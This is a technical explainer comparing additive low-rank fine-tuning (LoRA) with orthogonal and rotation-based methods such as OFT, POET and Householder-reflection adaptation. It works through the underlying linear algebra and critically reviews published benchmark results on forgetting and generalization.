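# Orthogonal and rotation-based fine-tuning compared with additive low-rank updates for changing model behavior

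## Two ways to change a model's weights

Fine-tuning trains a neural network further after its general pretraining, usually on a far smaller set of examples, to teach it a skill or change its behavior. The network stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers arranged in large matrices. There are two broad ways to change such a matrix efficiently. The standard method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds a small correction to it. The other approach, of which orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) is the best-known example, multiplies it by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates the weights without stretching them. Advocates of rotation say that it preserves more of what the model has already learned, and some add that behavior learned this way generalizes better to unfamiliar situations. Researchers have tried rotation on image generators and language models, and their results do not all agree.

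Most of a language model's weights belong to layers that do one simple thing: they take a vector x of n numbers and return a vector y = Wx of m numbers. W has m rows, and each row is the weight vector of one neuron. The neuron's output is the sum of its n weights times the n inputs, pair by pair, so it is large when x points the same way as the weights and zero when the two are perpendicular. A weight matrix is then a stack of neurons that all receive the same input. (Some papers store neurons as columns, which swaps left and right in every formula. Rows are the convention throughout.)

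Full fine-tuning retrains every entry of every such matrix. It is the most flexible option, but it needs the most memory. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) gives a rule of thumb of about 16 GB of GPU memory per billion parameters, or about 128 GB for a model with 8 billion. Each fine-tuned version is also a complete new copy of the model. An adapter avoids both problems by freezing the pretrained weights and training a small set of extra numbers. Early adapters were additional layers that slowed the model down. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) measured 20 to 30% more time per pass for two such designs on a mid-sized GPT-2 model handling one short input at a time. They designed LoRA partly to remove that delay.

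### Adding: LoRA

LoRA replaces W with

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and the rank r is small. The constant α sets the scale of the correction. Reading from the right, A boils the input x down to r numbers, and B turns those r numbers into a correction that the layer adds to Wx. An input perpendicular to all r rows of A goes through as if nobody had touched the layer. The bet behind the method is that the weight change a task calls for has a low "intrinsic rank", so that a handful of such channels is enough.

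W has mn entries, while A and B together have r(m + n). For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 8, this reduces the number of trainable parameters from 16.8 million to 65,536, a factor of 256.

Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model starts out exactly as pretraining left it. If both factors started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient of each is proportional to the other. Dividing by r keeps the expected size of the first update about the same at any rank, because BA is a sum of r rank-one pieces and the division makes the correction an average of them. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and others at Thinking Machines, reports that the best learning rate (the size of the training steps) changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512.

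After training, one can compute W + (α/r)BA once, store the result and discard the adapter. The merged model runs at the original speed, and subtracting the same product restores the original weights. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. With rank-4 updates to two matrices in each attention layer, the file stored for each task shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB.

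### Multiplying: rotations and singular values

An orthogonal matrix is a square matrix R with RᵀR = I. A two-dimensional example is the rotation by an angle θ, which has rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). At 90 degrees the rows are (0, −1) and (1, 0), and the vector (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3), which also has length 5. Multiplying by R preserves all lengths and angles because the inner product of Ra and Rb is aᵀRᵀRb = aᵀb. Reflections also satisfy RᵀR = I, and the literature tends to use "rotation" for both.

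The effect of a rotation R depends on which side of W it multiplies. WR is an input-side rotation. It turns all the neurons' weight vectors together, so every neuron keeps its length and its angle to every other neuron. This also preserves the hyperspherical energy, a measure of how tightly the neurons' directions cluster. RW is an output-side rotation. It mixes the neurons' outputs, so each new neuron is a combination of old ones, which generally changes both their lengths and the angles between them.

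Rotating a weight matrix from either side preserves its singular values, which are defined by the singular value decomposition, or SVD. Take the matrix W with rows (2, 2) and (−1, 1). It sends the input (1, 1) to (4, 0) and the input (−1, 1) to (0, 2). The two inputs are perpendicular, and so are the two outputs. Each input has length 1.41, so W stretches the first by a factor of 2.83 and the second by 1.41. These factors are the singular values of W. A matrix of any size can be decomposed in this way, written W = UΣVᵀ, into perpendicular input directions (the columns of V), perpendicular output directions (the columns of U) and strengths that link them one to one (the diagonal of Σ). The directions with the largest strengths span the principal subspace, and much of the argument about forgetting concerns what fine-tuning does there.

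An input-side rotation changes V, an output-side rotation changes U, and neither changes Σ. LoRA can change all three. Multiplying W by a rotation R is also an addition, since WR = W + W(R − I), so the two families differ in which additions they can make to W.

The word "orthogonal" has three technical meanings in this literature. *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning* (2023), which introduced OFT, uses it to describe the matrix R, a single rotation applied to all neurons. *OPLoRA* (2025) uses it to describe a restriction on additive updates. The method adds a low-rank correction as LoRA does, without rotating anything, but keeps the correction in a subspace perpendicular to directions that matter for existing knowledge. The related method O-LoRA keeps the updates for successive tasks perpendicular to one another. The third meaning concerns gradients. Some methods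 for learning tasks in sequence remove from each training step the part that points along the gradients of earlier tasks, which constrains the path of training but not the form of the final weight change.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) includes a comparison of O-LoRA with plain LoRA on a sequence of image-classification tasks. Forgetting was 12.9% against 13.5%, well within the noise, apparently because plain LoRA's updates were already about 60 degrees apart. A reader could take that for a negative result on orthogonal fine-tuning, and it has no bearing on rotation at all. (Hu and colleagues also call LoRA "orthogonal to many prior methods", by which they mean only that one can combine them.)

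### Three questions that run together

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on trivia questions to admit when it does not know an answer. The edit takes hold if the model admits ignorance on new trivia questions. It carries over to unfamiliar inputs if the model also does so when the question is about medicine or a bug in its own code. The rest of the model's behavior is intact if it can still do arithmetic, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

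A method can generalize well but preserve the model badly, or the reverse, though people easily confuse the two. *PEFT-Arena* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) scored learning and retention separately. Full fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on mathematics raised its mathematics score from 35.3 to 50.6 but lowered its general score from 47.0 to 34.2. Training on medical questions with VeRA, a LoRA variant that trains very few parameters, kept the general score at 47.0, but the medical score fell from 46.4 to 28.5. Few people would want either model, even though the first would rank higher on accuracy on the trained task and the second on retention.

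The geometric argument for rotation applies most directly to retaining old abilities. If the neurons keep their arrangement, the abilities that depend on it may keep working. The separate claim that rotation also helps new behavior generalize needs to be tested on out-of-distribution inputs, of a kind absent from the training data, because retention scores do not measure generalization.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

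Papers that compare forgetting between methods probably go wrong most often by not matching how much each method learned. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained the language model BERT on several tasks in a row. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. Yet full fine-tuning finished with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, so it must have learned a good deal more. The gap in forgetting can vanish when both methods learn the same amount. In an experiment from *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), full fine-tuning and LoRA each learned 168 questions from the knowledge test MMLU, but full fine-tuning lost 188 others and LoRA lost 176. On the medical test MedQA, LoRA lost slightly more than full fine-tuning.

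Any method can also forget little simply because it was trained lightly. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning, too, learns less and forgets less at lower learning rates, and that on GPT-2 its whole trade-off curve was generally better than LoRA's. Showing this requires a curve of learning against forgetting for each method rather than a single point.

Learning rates need tuning separately for each method. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, compared LoRA with nine of its variants and found that their best scores lay within one or two percentage points of each other. Their results on the small model Gemma-3-1B show how the choice of learning rate can change which method scores higher. PiSSA is LoRA with A and B started from W's largest singular values and their directions. At a learning rate of 0.00011, PiSSA scored 19.5 on mathematics and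 LoRA scored 15.7. At ten times that rate, LoRA scored 19.8 and PiSSA 15.5. With each at its own best rate, the scores were 20.7 and 20.5. Of 64 papers on LoRA variants that the team surveyed, 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate. None of the ten methods was a rotation, and the team did not measure forgetting. But separate tuning should matter even more for OFT, because its trainable numbers specify a rotation, and there is no reason to expect a step size that suits them to suit the entries of A and B.

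Comparisons should match the number of trainable parameters, which requires converting settings such as LoRA's rank and OFT's block size (the size of the small rotations from which it builds R) into parameter counts. Methods with equal counts can still change the weights by different amounts. Li, Lu and Liu, in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026), fine-tuned the image generator FLUX with about 38 million trainable parameters for LoRA and 39 million for OFT, each at its own selected learning rate. LoRA moved the weights by 0.8% of their overall size and OFT by 10.6%.

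A fair comparison should also put the adapters in the same layers. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between words, with feed-forward (MLP) layers, which process each word separately and hold most of the weights. Thinking Machines put LoRA only in the attention layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then only in the MLP layers, with about 250 million trainable parameters each time, and the attention-only version did clearly worse. Published comparisons often don't keep the layers the same. Li and colleagues point out that PiSSA's main tests adapted all linear layers for one pass over the data, while those of HRA, a rotation method built from reflections, adapted two matrix types for two passes.

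Finally, results depend on the random seed, which sets the starting values of A and the order of the training examples. In *How Small Can You Go?* (2026), a small model that turns questions into database queries scored 0.386, 0.278 and 0.276 under three seeds with the same rank-2 LoRA setup. The best of these scores equals the worst rank-4 score. The error bars that papers usually print reflect only the sampling variance from a limited number of test questions. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variance between training runs was about twice as large. The spread across seeds also depends on the method, and it differed fivefold between LoRA and full fine-tuning over 15 shared seeds in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026). On the most variable language task in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), the standard deviation was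 more than four points of accuracy.

Li and colleagues reviewed 64 method papers linked to a widely used software library (a different 64 from Lee's). They could establish that data, layers and parameter budgets were comparable in 25 papers, that training runs were repeated with a proper error estimate in nine, and that at least three learning rates were tuned separately for each method in seven. No comparison met all their criteria. Most of the other papers were unclear rather than plainly deficient, so the counts reflect how fully experiments were reported as much as how well they were done.

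These conditions may decide the main dispute. Huang and colleagues matched parameter budgets and found that OFT gave the best balance of learning and retention. Li and colleagues also matched budgets, but they tuned each method's learning rate, ran three seeds and found no consistent advantage for rotation. Li's team reports that the earlier benchmark used one shared learning rate and a single run per configuration. This plausibly explains the disagreement but has not been demonstrated, because the two teams also trained on different data and measured forgetting differently. Huang's team used tests of instruction following, knowledge and reasoning, while for language models Li's team used the rise in prediction error on encyclopedia text.

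## Orthogonal fine-tuning and the hyperspherical energy argument

The argument that rotation protects what a model has learned began with image generators. In *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning*, Zeju Qiu, Weiyang Liu and others introduced orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) to fine-tune Stable Diffusion, a model that turns text prompts into pictures, without ruining it. With existing methods, too many training steps made the model produce garbled images, and the right number of steps varied by task.

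They worked on two kinds of task. In subject-driven generation, the model trains on a few photographs of one particular cat and then has to draw that cat in new situations, such as wearing a yellow shirt. The usual method, DreamBooth, retrains the whole model at a low learning rate. In controllable generation, the model receives a second input along with the prompt, for example a map that marks which regions are sky, road or building, and the picture has to fit it. The usual method there, ControlNet, attaches an extra network with 361 million parameters. The OFT team put LoRA and OFT into the same attention layers and got these scores:

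| Test | LoRA | OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness to the subject (DINO) | 0.613 | 0.632 |
| Match to the prompt, subject task (CLIP-T) | 0.237 | 0.237 |
| Variety of images, subject task (LPIPS) | 0.744 | 0.746 |
| Match to an edge drawing (IoU) | 0.168 | 0.193 |
| Match to a region map (mean IoU, %) | 22.98 | 27.06 |
| Error in the position of facial landmarks (lower is better) | 7.68 | 7.07 |

IoU measures the overlap between what the control image specifies and what the generated picture contains. Real photographs of the subjects score 0.703 on DINO, so a gain of 0.019 is noticeable but modest. OFT also learned faster. On the face task, it took 8 passes over the data to reach the error that LoRA reached after 20.

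Most of these scores measure how well the model learned its new task. FID comes closest to measuring retention. It is a distance between generated and real images that grows as the generated images become less realistic. On the region-map task, FID was nearly identical across methods, at 30.8 for a constrained version of OFT and 30.9 for both LoRA and ControlNet. Results from training far too long are better evidence that OFT protects what the model already knew. Fifty people chose between pictures from DreamBooth, LoRA and OFT. After 1,000 steps, about where all three methods do best, OFT received 45.1% of the votes for image quality and LoRA 19.2%. After 10,000 steps, OFT received 87.6% and LoRA 0.8%. These votes only rank the methods against each other, so OFT's pictures could have been poor too.

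Other teams have since repeated parts of this comparison. In *ETHER*, Bini, Roth and colleagues (2024) reran the subject task and got a DINO score of 0.660 for LoRA and 0.652 for OFT, although LoRA had 0.8 million trainable parameters and OFT had 11.6 million. In *Amortizing Exact Orthogonality*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested region maps with several parameter budgets and learning rates for each method. LoRA's best overlap was 24.6%, against 27.8% for OFTv2, a newer and faster implementation of OFT. OFT's lead on region maps therefore seems solid, but its lead on likeness probably reflected how the original team set up LoRA.

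### Building the rotation

OFT replaces W with WR and trains only R, which all the neurons in a layer share. This is equivalent to rotating the layer's input and leaving W unchanged, because (WR)x = W(Rx).

Gradient descent can't simply adjust the entries of R, since almost any small change to an orthogonal matrix makes it stop being orthogonal. The Cayley transform avoids the problem. It starts from a skew-symmetric matrix Q, meaning that Qᵀ = −Q, and computes

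R = (I + Q)(I − Q)⁻¹

The entries of Q above the diagonal can take any values. The entries below it are their negatives, and the diagonal is zero. Transposing I + Q gives I − Q, so

RᵀR = (I + Q)⁻¹(I − Q)(I + Q)(I − Q)⁻¹

The two middle factors commute, so everything cancels and the product is I. Training can therefore change the entries of Q freely while R remains a rotation.

In two dimensions Q contains a single free number q. Give it the rows (0, −q) and (q, 0). Then R has the rows

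(1 − q², −2q)/(1 + q²) and (2q, 1 − q²)/(1 + q²)

which is a rotation by 2 arctan q. With q = 0.1 the rows are (0.980, −0.198) and (0.198, 0.980), a rotation by about 11.4 degrees. With q = 0 there is no rotation at all, so OFT starts training from Q = 0. The angle approaches 180 degrees only as q grows without limit, and no value of q produces a reflection. The OFT team found that doing without reflections made no difference in practice.

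A full rotation of 4,096 inputs has 4,096 × 4,095/2 free parameters, or about 8.4 million, which is too many for an efficient adapter. OFT therefore makes R block-diagonal, so that it divides the inputs into groups and rotates each group separately. With groups of 32, R has 128 blocks with 496 free parameters each, or 63,488 in total. This is close to the 65,536 parameters of a rank-8 LoRA on a square matrix of the same size.

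The drawback is that a block can't mix inputs from different groups. On the OFT paper's region-map task, overlap was 27.2% with two blocks per matrix, 27.1% with four, 24.1% with eight and 21.0% with sixteen. The main results use four blocks. With sixteen, OFT would have scored below LoRA, so its advantage depended on fairly large blocks.

Inverting I − Q at every training step is slow, so OFTv2 replaces the inverse with the first few terms of the series I + Q + Q² + …, which makes R only approximately orthogonal. In the two-dimensional example, the crudest such approximation is I + 2Q, with rows (1, −0.2) and (0.2, 1). It rotates every vector by 11.3 degrees but also lengthens it by 2%. OFTv2 keeps more terms, and when Zhao and colleagues checked 5,184 trained blocks at the default setting, the worst block could lengthen a vector by about 0.7%, and most were far closer to a true rotation.

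### What hyperspherical energy measures

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Learning towards Minimum Hyperspherical Energy*, took the idea from a puzzle in physics called the Thomson problem, which asks where a number of electrons will settle on a sphere if they all repel one another. They treated neurons as the electrons. Scale each neuron's weight vector wᵢ to length one and call the result ŵᵢ. The hyperspherical energy of the layer is

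HE(W) = Σ 1/‖ŵᵢ − ŵⱼ‖

where the sum runs over all pairs with i ≠ j. (The 2018 definition allows other powers of the distance. OFT uses this one.) Two neurons that point in nearly the same direction contribute a very large term, and two that point in opposite directions contribute the least possible.

Early work tried to minimize hyperspherical energy. Liu and colleagues added it to the training loss as a penalty, to keep neurons from learning almost the same feature, and got better generalization in object and face recognition. In *Regularizing Neural Networks via Minimizing Hyperspherical Energy*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2019) then showed that minimizing the energy directly becomes difficult in high dimensions, so they first projected the neurons into fewer dimensions.

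OFT uses the same quantity but tries to keep it at its pretrained value instead of lowering it, on the grounds that pushing a trained model's neurons apart might destroy what it learned in pretraining. The earlier results suggest that networks with well-spread neurons generalize better, but they don't support the separate claim that a network forgets less if the spread of its neurons stays constant.

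To support the argument, the team trained a small autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, on 1,000 pictures of flowers. A neuron's output depends on the lengths of its weight vector and its input, and on the angle between them. When the team kept only the angles, the reconstructions were almost perfect apart from some distortion of color, but keeping only the lengths made them useless.

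The angle in the flower experiment, however, is between a neuron and its input, while OFT preserves the angles between neurons. OFT has to change the angles between neurons and their inputs, or the model could not learn anything. The experiment is a reason to think that directions are a good thing to adjust, but the idea that the angles between neurons hold a network's knowledge is a further hypothesis, and the OFT team described it as one.

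### Why an input-side rotation keeps the energy

The mathematical part of the argument is correct and short. Row i of WR is wᵢR. It has the same length as wᵢ, so scaling it to length one gives ŵᵢR. The distance between two such rows is

‖ŵᵢR − ŵⱼR‖ = ‖(ŵᵢ − ŵⱼ)R‖ = ‖ŵᵢ − ŵⱼ‖

so every term in the sum stays as it was, and so does the total.

The neurons' lengths and angles and the singular values also stay fixed, because they depend only on WWᵀ, the table of inner products between neurons, which the rotation leaves unchanged: (WR)(WR)ᵀ = WRRᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, prove that this holds no matter how often one merges the rotation into the weights and starts again. Their proof requires exact arithmetic and an exactly orthogonal R, so it does not cover the default OFT in Hugging Face's widely used fine-tuning library,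 which relies on the truncated series.

The energy can change when R is on the output side. It does, for example, when W has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, and R is the 90-degree rotation with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0).

| Matrix | Rows | Angle between rows | Energy | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | (1, 0), (1, 1) | 45° | 2.61 | 1.62, 0.62 |
| WR | (0, −1), (1, −1) | 45° | 2.61 | 1.62, 0.62 |
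| RW | (−1, −1), (1, 0) | 135° | 1.08 | 1.62, 0.62 |

The input-side rotation turned both neurons together. The output-side rotation replaced the first neuron with minus the second, and the second with the first, which increased the angle between them from 45 to 135 degrees. The singular values are the same in all three matrices, so we can't use them to determine whether the energy has changed.

Published work sometimes confuses the two. In *HOFT*, Moreno Arcas, Sanchis and colleagues (2025) rotate W from both sides and say this preserves the hyperspherical energy because the singular values stay the same. The example shows that the energy can change even when the singular values do not. Multiplying the neuron (1, 1) by ten does the reverse, changing the singular values but not the energy, because the energy formula does not depend on length.

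An output-side rotation acts on the output Wx, so it preserves the length of every output and the angle between the outputs for any two inputs. An input-side rotation generally changes both. The energy argument gives no reason to think that a network's knowledge lies in the angles between neurons rather than in the angles between the layer's outputs.

### Constant energy and preserved function

In the same example, W and WR have the same energy but compute different functions. W sends the input x = (1, 0) to the output (1, 1), while WR sends it to (0, 1). WR preserves the set of outputs that the layer can produce from inputs of a given length, but it changes which input leads to which output, and the earlier layers still supply the old inputs.

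By this argument, a random rotation should also leave a model working, because it keeps the energy exactly the same. Few people would expect that, since the rotation would scramble the inputs to every layer. Bini and colleagues tested something similar by applying random transformations of increasing strength to Stable Diffusion. With OFT's rotations, the images became incoherent as R moved away from the identity matrix I.

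A test in the OFT paper supports the same conclusion. OFT was much more stable than DreamBooth or LoRA, but by step 9,000 it too was producing collapsed images, while its constrained version, COFT, was still producing good ones. Both methods use a rotation, so both preserve the energy. The only difference is that COFT limits the distance ‖R − I‖.

Limiting the rotation would help because rotating the input changes the layer's output by W(R − I)x, whose length is at most ‖W‖ ‖R − I‖ ‖x‖. A small rotation therefore guarantees a small change for every input, including inputs unrelated to the fine-tuning data. Constant hyperspherical energy does not guarantee this. At least part of the protection must therefore come from staying close to the starting weights, and a well-chosen learning rate can keep any method close to them.

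The OFT team also tracked the energy during training. It changed under DreamBooth and LoRA, whose pictures went on to deteriorate, and stayed flat under OFT. This is suggestive, but a model that has moved a long way from its starting point will tend to show both a changed energy and worse pictures, even if neither causes the other. (Researchers have since measured the energy in preference tuning and in sequential fact editing as well.)

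### Removing the constraint

A more direct test is to remove only the orthogonality constraint from OFT. The OFT paper reports this test on a controllable generation task, where the model produced no realistic images without the constraint.

Bini and colleagues ran the same kind of control and found almost no difference from OFT. Their control multiplies W by a block-diagonal matrix that has the same shape as OFT's and also starts from the identity, but its entries can take any values. They used the same learning rates for both.

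| Test | OFT | Same method without orthogonality |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness to the subject (DINO) | 0.652 | 0.648 |
| Match to the prompt, subject task (CLIP-T) | 0.241 | 0.245 |
| Variety of images, subject task (LPIPS) | 0.725 | 0.730 |
| Match to a region map (mean IoU, %) | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| FID on the region-map task (lower is better) | 31.1 | 29.9 |

They confirmed that the energy changed in the unconstrained version. Their best method, a loosened form of reflection, changed it even more and scored higher than OFT on both tasks. They concluded that OFT's stability comes from multiplying the weights instead of adding to them, and that distance from the identity matters more than energy.

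This is good evidence against energy as the explanation, but it has limits. The learning rates were low, 0.00006 for subjects and 0.00001 for region maps. If the multiplying matrix stays close to the identity, it also stays close to orthogonal, so the constraint has little effect. Bini and colleagues did see the two versions diverge at higher learning rates, although both worked best in the same range. The original team's unconstrained run might therefore have failed completely because its steps were too large. The scores also cover only the new task or the look of its images, and nobody checked whether the unconstrained model had become worse at generating everything else.

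Zhao and colleagues give the best reply so far. They train a matrix W(I + S), where S is skew-symmetric. The factor I + S is the crude approximation to a rotation from the two-dimensional example, and it stretches vectors more as S grows. They periodically replace I + S with the nearest true rotation, multiply that into W and reset S to zero. Training without this correction shows what happens as orthogonality is gradually lost.

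On region maps, the overlap was 29.5% with a repair after every pass over the data and 26.3% without repairs. On six language-understanding tasks, the average score was 89.5 with repairs and 87.8 without, and the repaired version scored higher with all five random seeds. Repairs had the largest effect on forgetting. When Qwen2.5 was trained on mathematics, following the benchmark from Huang and colleagues, it lost 2.5 points of general ability with repairs, about the same as with OFTv2, and 13.4 points without repairs.

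So orthogonality can matter a great deal, but another result from the same experiment is awkward for the energy argument. Zhao and colleagues took the model trained without repairs and converted its matrices into exact rotations at the end. This restored the energy of every adapted layer to its pretrained value but recovered only 0.24 points of general ability. The converted model had the same energy as the model trained with repairs, yet it had forgotten about five times as much.

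They think repairs work by keeping the matrix near the rotations throughout training, and that repairing only the final weights comes too late. This seems right, although "near" can be quite loose. In the run that lost 2.5 points, the matrix at times stretched some directions by 28% before the next repair.

There are other reasons for caution about the size of the effect. I + S can stretch vectors but never shrink them, so the experiment tests only one way of losing orthogonality, and a less forgiving one than the free matrices in *ETHER*. The team also used the benchmark's released settings unchanged, and the unrepaired version might have forgotten less at a lower learning rate. On a test of grammatical judgment where S stayed small, schedules ranging from 2,680 repairs to none gave scores within noise of each other. Orthogonality therefore appears to be a useful safeguard when training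 steps are large.

### From energy to singular values

Some of OFT's creators have themselves moved on from energy, at least for training models from scratch. Qiu, Buchholz and colleagues (2025), in *Reparameterized LLM Training via Orthogonal Equivalence Transformation*, introduced a method called POET that preserves only the singular values. It starts from a random matrix W₀, leaves it frozen, and trains a rotation on each side:

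W = PW₀R

Here R rotates the inputs, as in OFT, and P mixes the neurons. They added P because they considered preserving the energy too restrictive in pretraining. With R alone, the inner products between neurons would keep their randomly initialized values throughout training.

Adding P doubles the degrees of freedom. A square matrix with n rows has n² entries. Rotating one side provides n(n − 1)/2 degrees of freedom, slightly less than half of that. Rotating both sides provides n(n − 1), which leaves only the n singular values fixed. For n = 4,096, that is 4,096 fixed numbers out of 16.8 million. Qiu and colleagues also cite a theorem that, for non-square matrices, any linear map that always preserves the largest singular value must consist of a rotation on each side, so no linear method with this property offers a wider choice.

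POET preserves singular values for a different reason than OFT preserves hyperspherical energy. A layer's largest singular value is the most it can amplify an input, and some theoretical bounds on generalization are tighter when that value is small. Ordinary training tends to make a few singular values grow large, while POET keeps them at their initial values, apart from small numerical errors.

Qiu and colleagues trained a Llama-style model with 1.3 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of web text. POET reached a perplexity of 13.70, compared with 14.73 for AdamW, the standard optimizer (lower perplexity means the model predicts text better). POET trained 407 million parameters at a time, compared with AdamW's 1.21 billion. To limit the computing resources it needs, POET rotates a randomly chosen subset of the dimensions, merges the result into the weights after a few hundred steps, and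 picks a new subset. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *POET-X*, have since reduced those resources enough to pretrain models with billions of parameters on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues compared the two aims directly by dividing a fixed number of trainable parameters between R and P in seven ways. Giving all of them to R amounts to energy-preserving training. An even split did best, so the looser constraint worked better for the same number of parameters.

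The same team argues that POET still keeps hyperspherical energy low on average, because the neurons of a random Gaussian matrix are spread evenly in all directions, and rotating such a matrix gives another of the same kind. This holds for rotations chosen in advance, but training chooses P and R with W₀ already in place, and the two-by-two example shows that an output-side rotation can change the energy substantially. The team's measurements are more persuasive than the proof. In a 60-million-parameter model, the energy stayed lower under POET than under AdamW.

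None of this bears much on forgetting, since a random matrix contains no knowledge to protect. Qiu and colleagues also fine-tuned BART-large, an older language model, to summarize news articles. On the XSum dataset, POET scored 45.2 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Full fine-tuning scored 45.1, OFT 44.1 and LoRA 43.4. POET had 145 million trainable parameters and OFT had 8.5 million, so POET's 1.1-point lead over OFT may have come from the additional parameters rather than the freedom to change the energy.

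## Householder reflections, orthogonal and low-rank at once

LoRA adds a low-rank matrix and OFT multiplies by an orthogonal one, but a single update can do both. The simplest case is a Householder reflection, which flips one direction and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. *Bridging The Gap between Low-rank and Orthogonal Adaptation via Householder Reflection Adaptation* (Yuan, Liu and Xu, 2024) introduces HRA, a fine-tuning method built from a chain of these reflections.

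### A reflection is a rank-one update

Take a vector u of length one. The reflection that flips it is

H = I − 2uuᵀ

This is orthogonal because HᵀH = I − 4uuᵀ + 4u(uᵀu)uᵀ, and the last two terms cancel when uᵀu = 1. Applying it to the input side of W gives

WH = W(I − 2uuᵀ) = W − 2(Wu)uᵀ

Wu is a column of m numbers and uᵀ is a row of n numbers, so their product is a rank-one matrix. In LoRA's terms, A is uᵀ and B is −2Wu.

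For example, let W have rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and let u = (0.6, 0.8). Then Wu = (0.6, 1.4), and the correction −2(Wu)uᵀ has rows (−0.72, −0.96) and (−1.68, −2.24), both multiples of u. Adding it to W gives the rows (0.28, −0.96) and (−0.68, −1.24). These still have lengths 1 and 1.41 and are still 45 degrees apart, as they would be after a rotation. The input (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to u, still produces the output (0.8, 0.2), and a LoRA update can also leave some inputs' outputs unchanged in this way.

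With r reflections in a row, an input perpendicular to all r vectors passes through unchanged, so the total change to W has rank at most r. Yuan and colleagues write the result as

WH₁H₂…Hᵣ = W + (WUΓ)Uᵀ

where the columns of U are the reflection vectors and Γ is a small triangular matrix computed from them. This is LoRA with A = Uᵀ and with B fixed by W and A. HRA therefore trains rn numbers where LoRA trains r(m + n), or 32,768 against 65,536 for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 8. It gives up the freedom to choose B, which is what lets LoRA change the neurons' lengths and angles.

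The usual block-diagonal OFT turns almost every input direction a little, so its change to W generally has full rank. HRA instead turns a few directions, possibly by a lot.

### Starting from the unchanged model

LoRA starts with an update of zero and OFT with a rotation of zero degrees, so neither changes the model at first. A single reflection always changes it, because H flips u whatever u is. Using reflections in pairs solves this, since two identical reflections cancel. Moreno Arcas and colleagues initialize their method, HOFT, with random vectors that each appear twice. As training moves the two vectors in a pair apart, their reflections combine into a rotation by twice the angle between them, so the model can change gradually.

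An odd number of reflections can never cancel out to the identity. Yuan and colleagues used seven for their subject-driven image task, so by their formula that model began with at least one direction flipped in every adapted matrix. This may matter little when there are hundreds of other directions.

Bini and colleagues' method, ETHER, keeps the flip and uses one reflection per block. Each block therefore stays at a fixed distance from the identity, which they regard as a safeguard because no learning rate can push the matrix further away. Their relaxed version, I − uuᵀ + vvᵀ with unit vectors u and v, equals the identity when u = v but is generally not orthogonal.

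### What HRA's penalty trades off

HRA can add a penalty to the training loss, λ‖I − UᵀU‖², which pushes the reflection vectors to be perpendicular to one another. Setting λ = 0 leaves them unconstrained. At the other extreme, the method makes them exactly perpendicular, and the chain of reflections simplifies to I − 2UUᵀ.

Yuan and colleagues describe the penalty as a trade between capacity and regularity, since it shrinks the set of matrices that HRA can reach. But they point out that it also pushes the model away from its pretrained weights, because perpendicular reflections can't partly cancel and so allow the largest possible change. The strict version can't start from the unchanged model. With 32 random perpendicular vectors in a layer with 4,096 inputs, it would begin by changing the weights by about 18% of their overall size. If OFT protects a model mainly by staying near the starting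 weights, the penalty seems to work against that protection.

The results below are for DeBERTaV3 on the language-understanding tasks in GLUE, Llama-2 7B on the school math problems in GSM8K, and Stable Diffusion on the two image tasks from the OFT paper.

| Method | GLUE average | GSM8K (%) | Likeness to the subject (DINO) | Match to a region map (mean IoU, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 88.5 | 50.2 | 0.613 | 22.98 |
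| OFT | 89.8 | 50.1 | 0.632 | 27.06 |
| HRA, no penalty | 90.1 | 55.8 | 0.670 | 29.45 |
| HRA, mild penalty | 90.0 | 56.3 | 0.661 | 29.27 |
| HRA, strictly perpendicular | 89.1 | 52.8 | 0.651 | 28.15 |

A mild penalty made little difference, and strict perpendicularity usually hurt. On the face task, it doubled the error in landmark positions from 5.56 to 11.11. The exception was the subject task, where the strict version produced images that matched the prompts better (0.274 against 0.238) and were more varied, but looked less like the subject.

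HRA beat LoRA and OFT throughout, with fewer trainable parameters than either, but several of these leads look unreliable. The image scores for LoRA and OFT are identical to those in the original OFT paper, so the HRA team probably copied them. The real photographs score 0.764 in the HRA paper and 0.703 in the OFT paper, which suggests that the two likeness tests were set up differently. Bini and colleagues report a higher score for LoRA, 0.660, which is close to HRA's score.

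The GLUE result depends on the scoring method. In the HRA paper, Yuan and colleagues report development-set scores. Zhao, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LOFT*, tested the same DeBERTa model on six of the tasks, but they split the development set, choosing the best checkpoint on one part and scoring it on the other, which is safer. On these six tasks, OFT leads LoRA by 1.7 points in the HRA paper, but LoRA leads OFTv2 by 1.6 points in *LOFT*.

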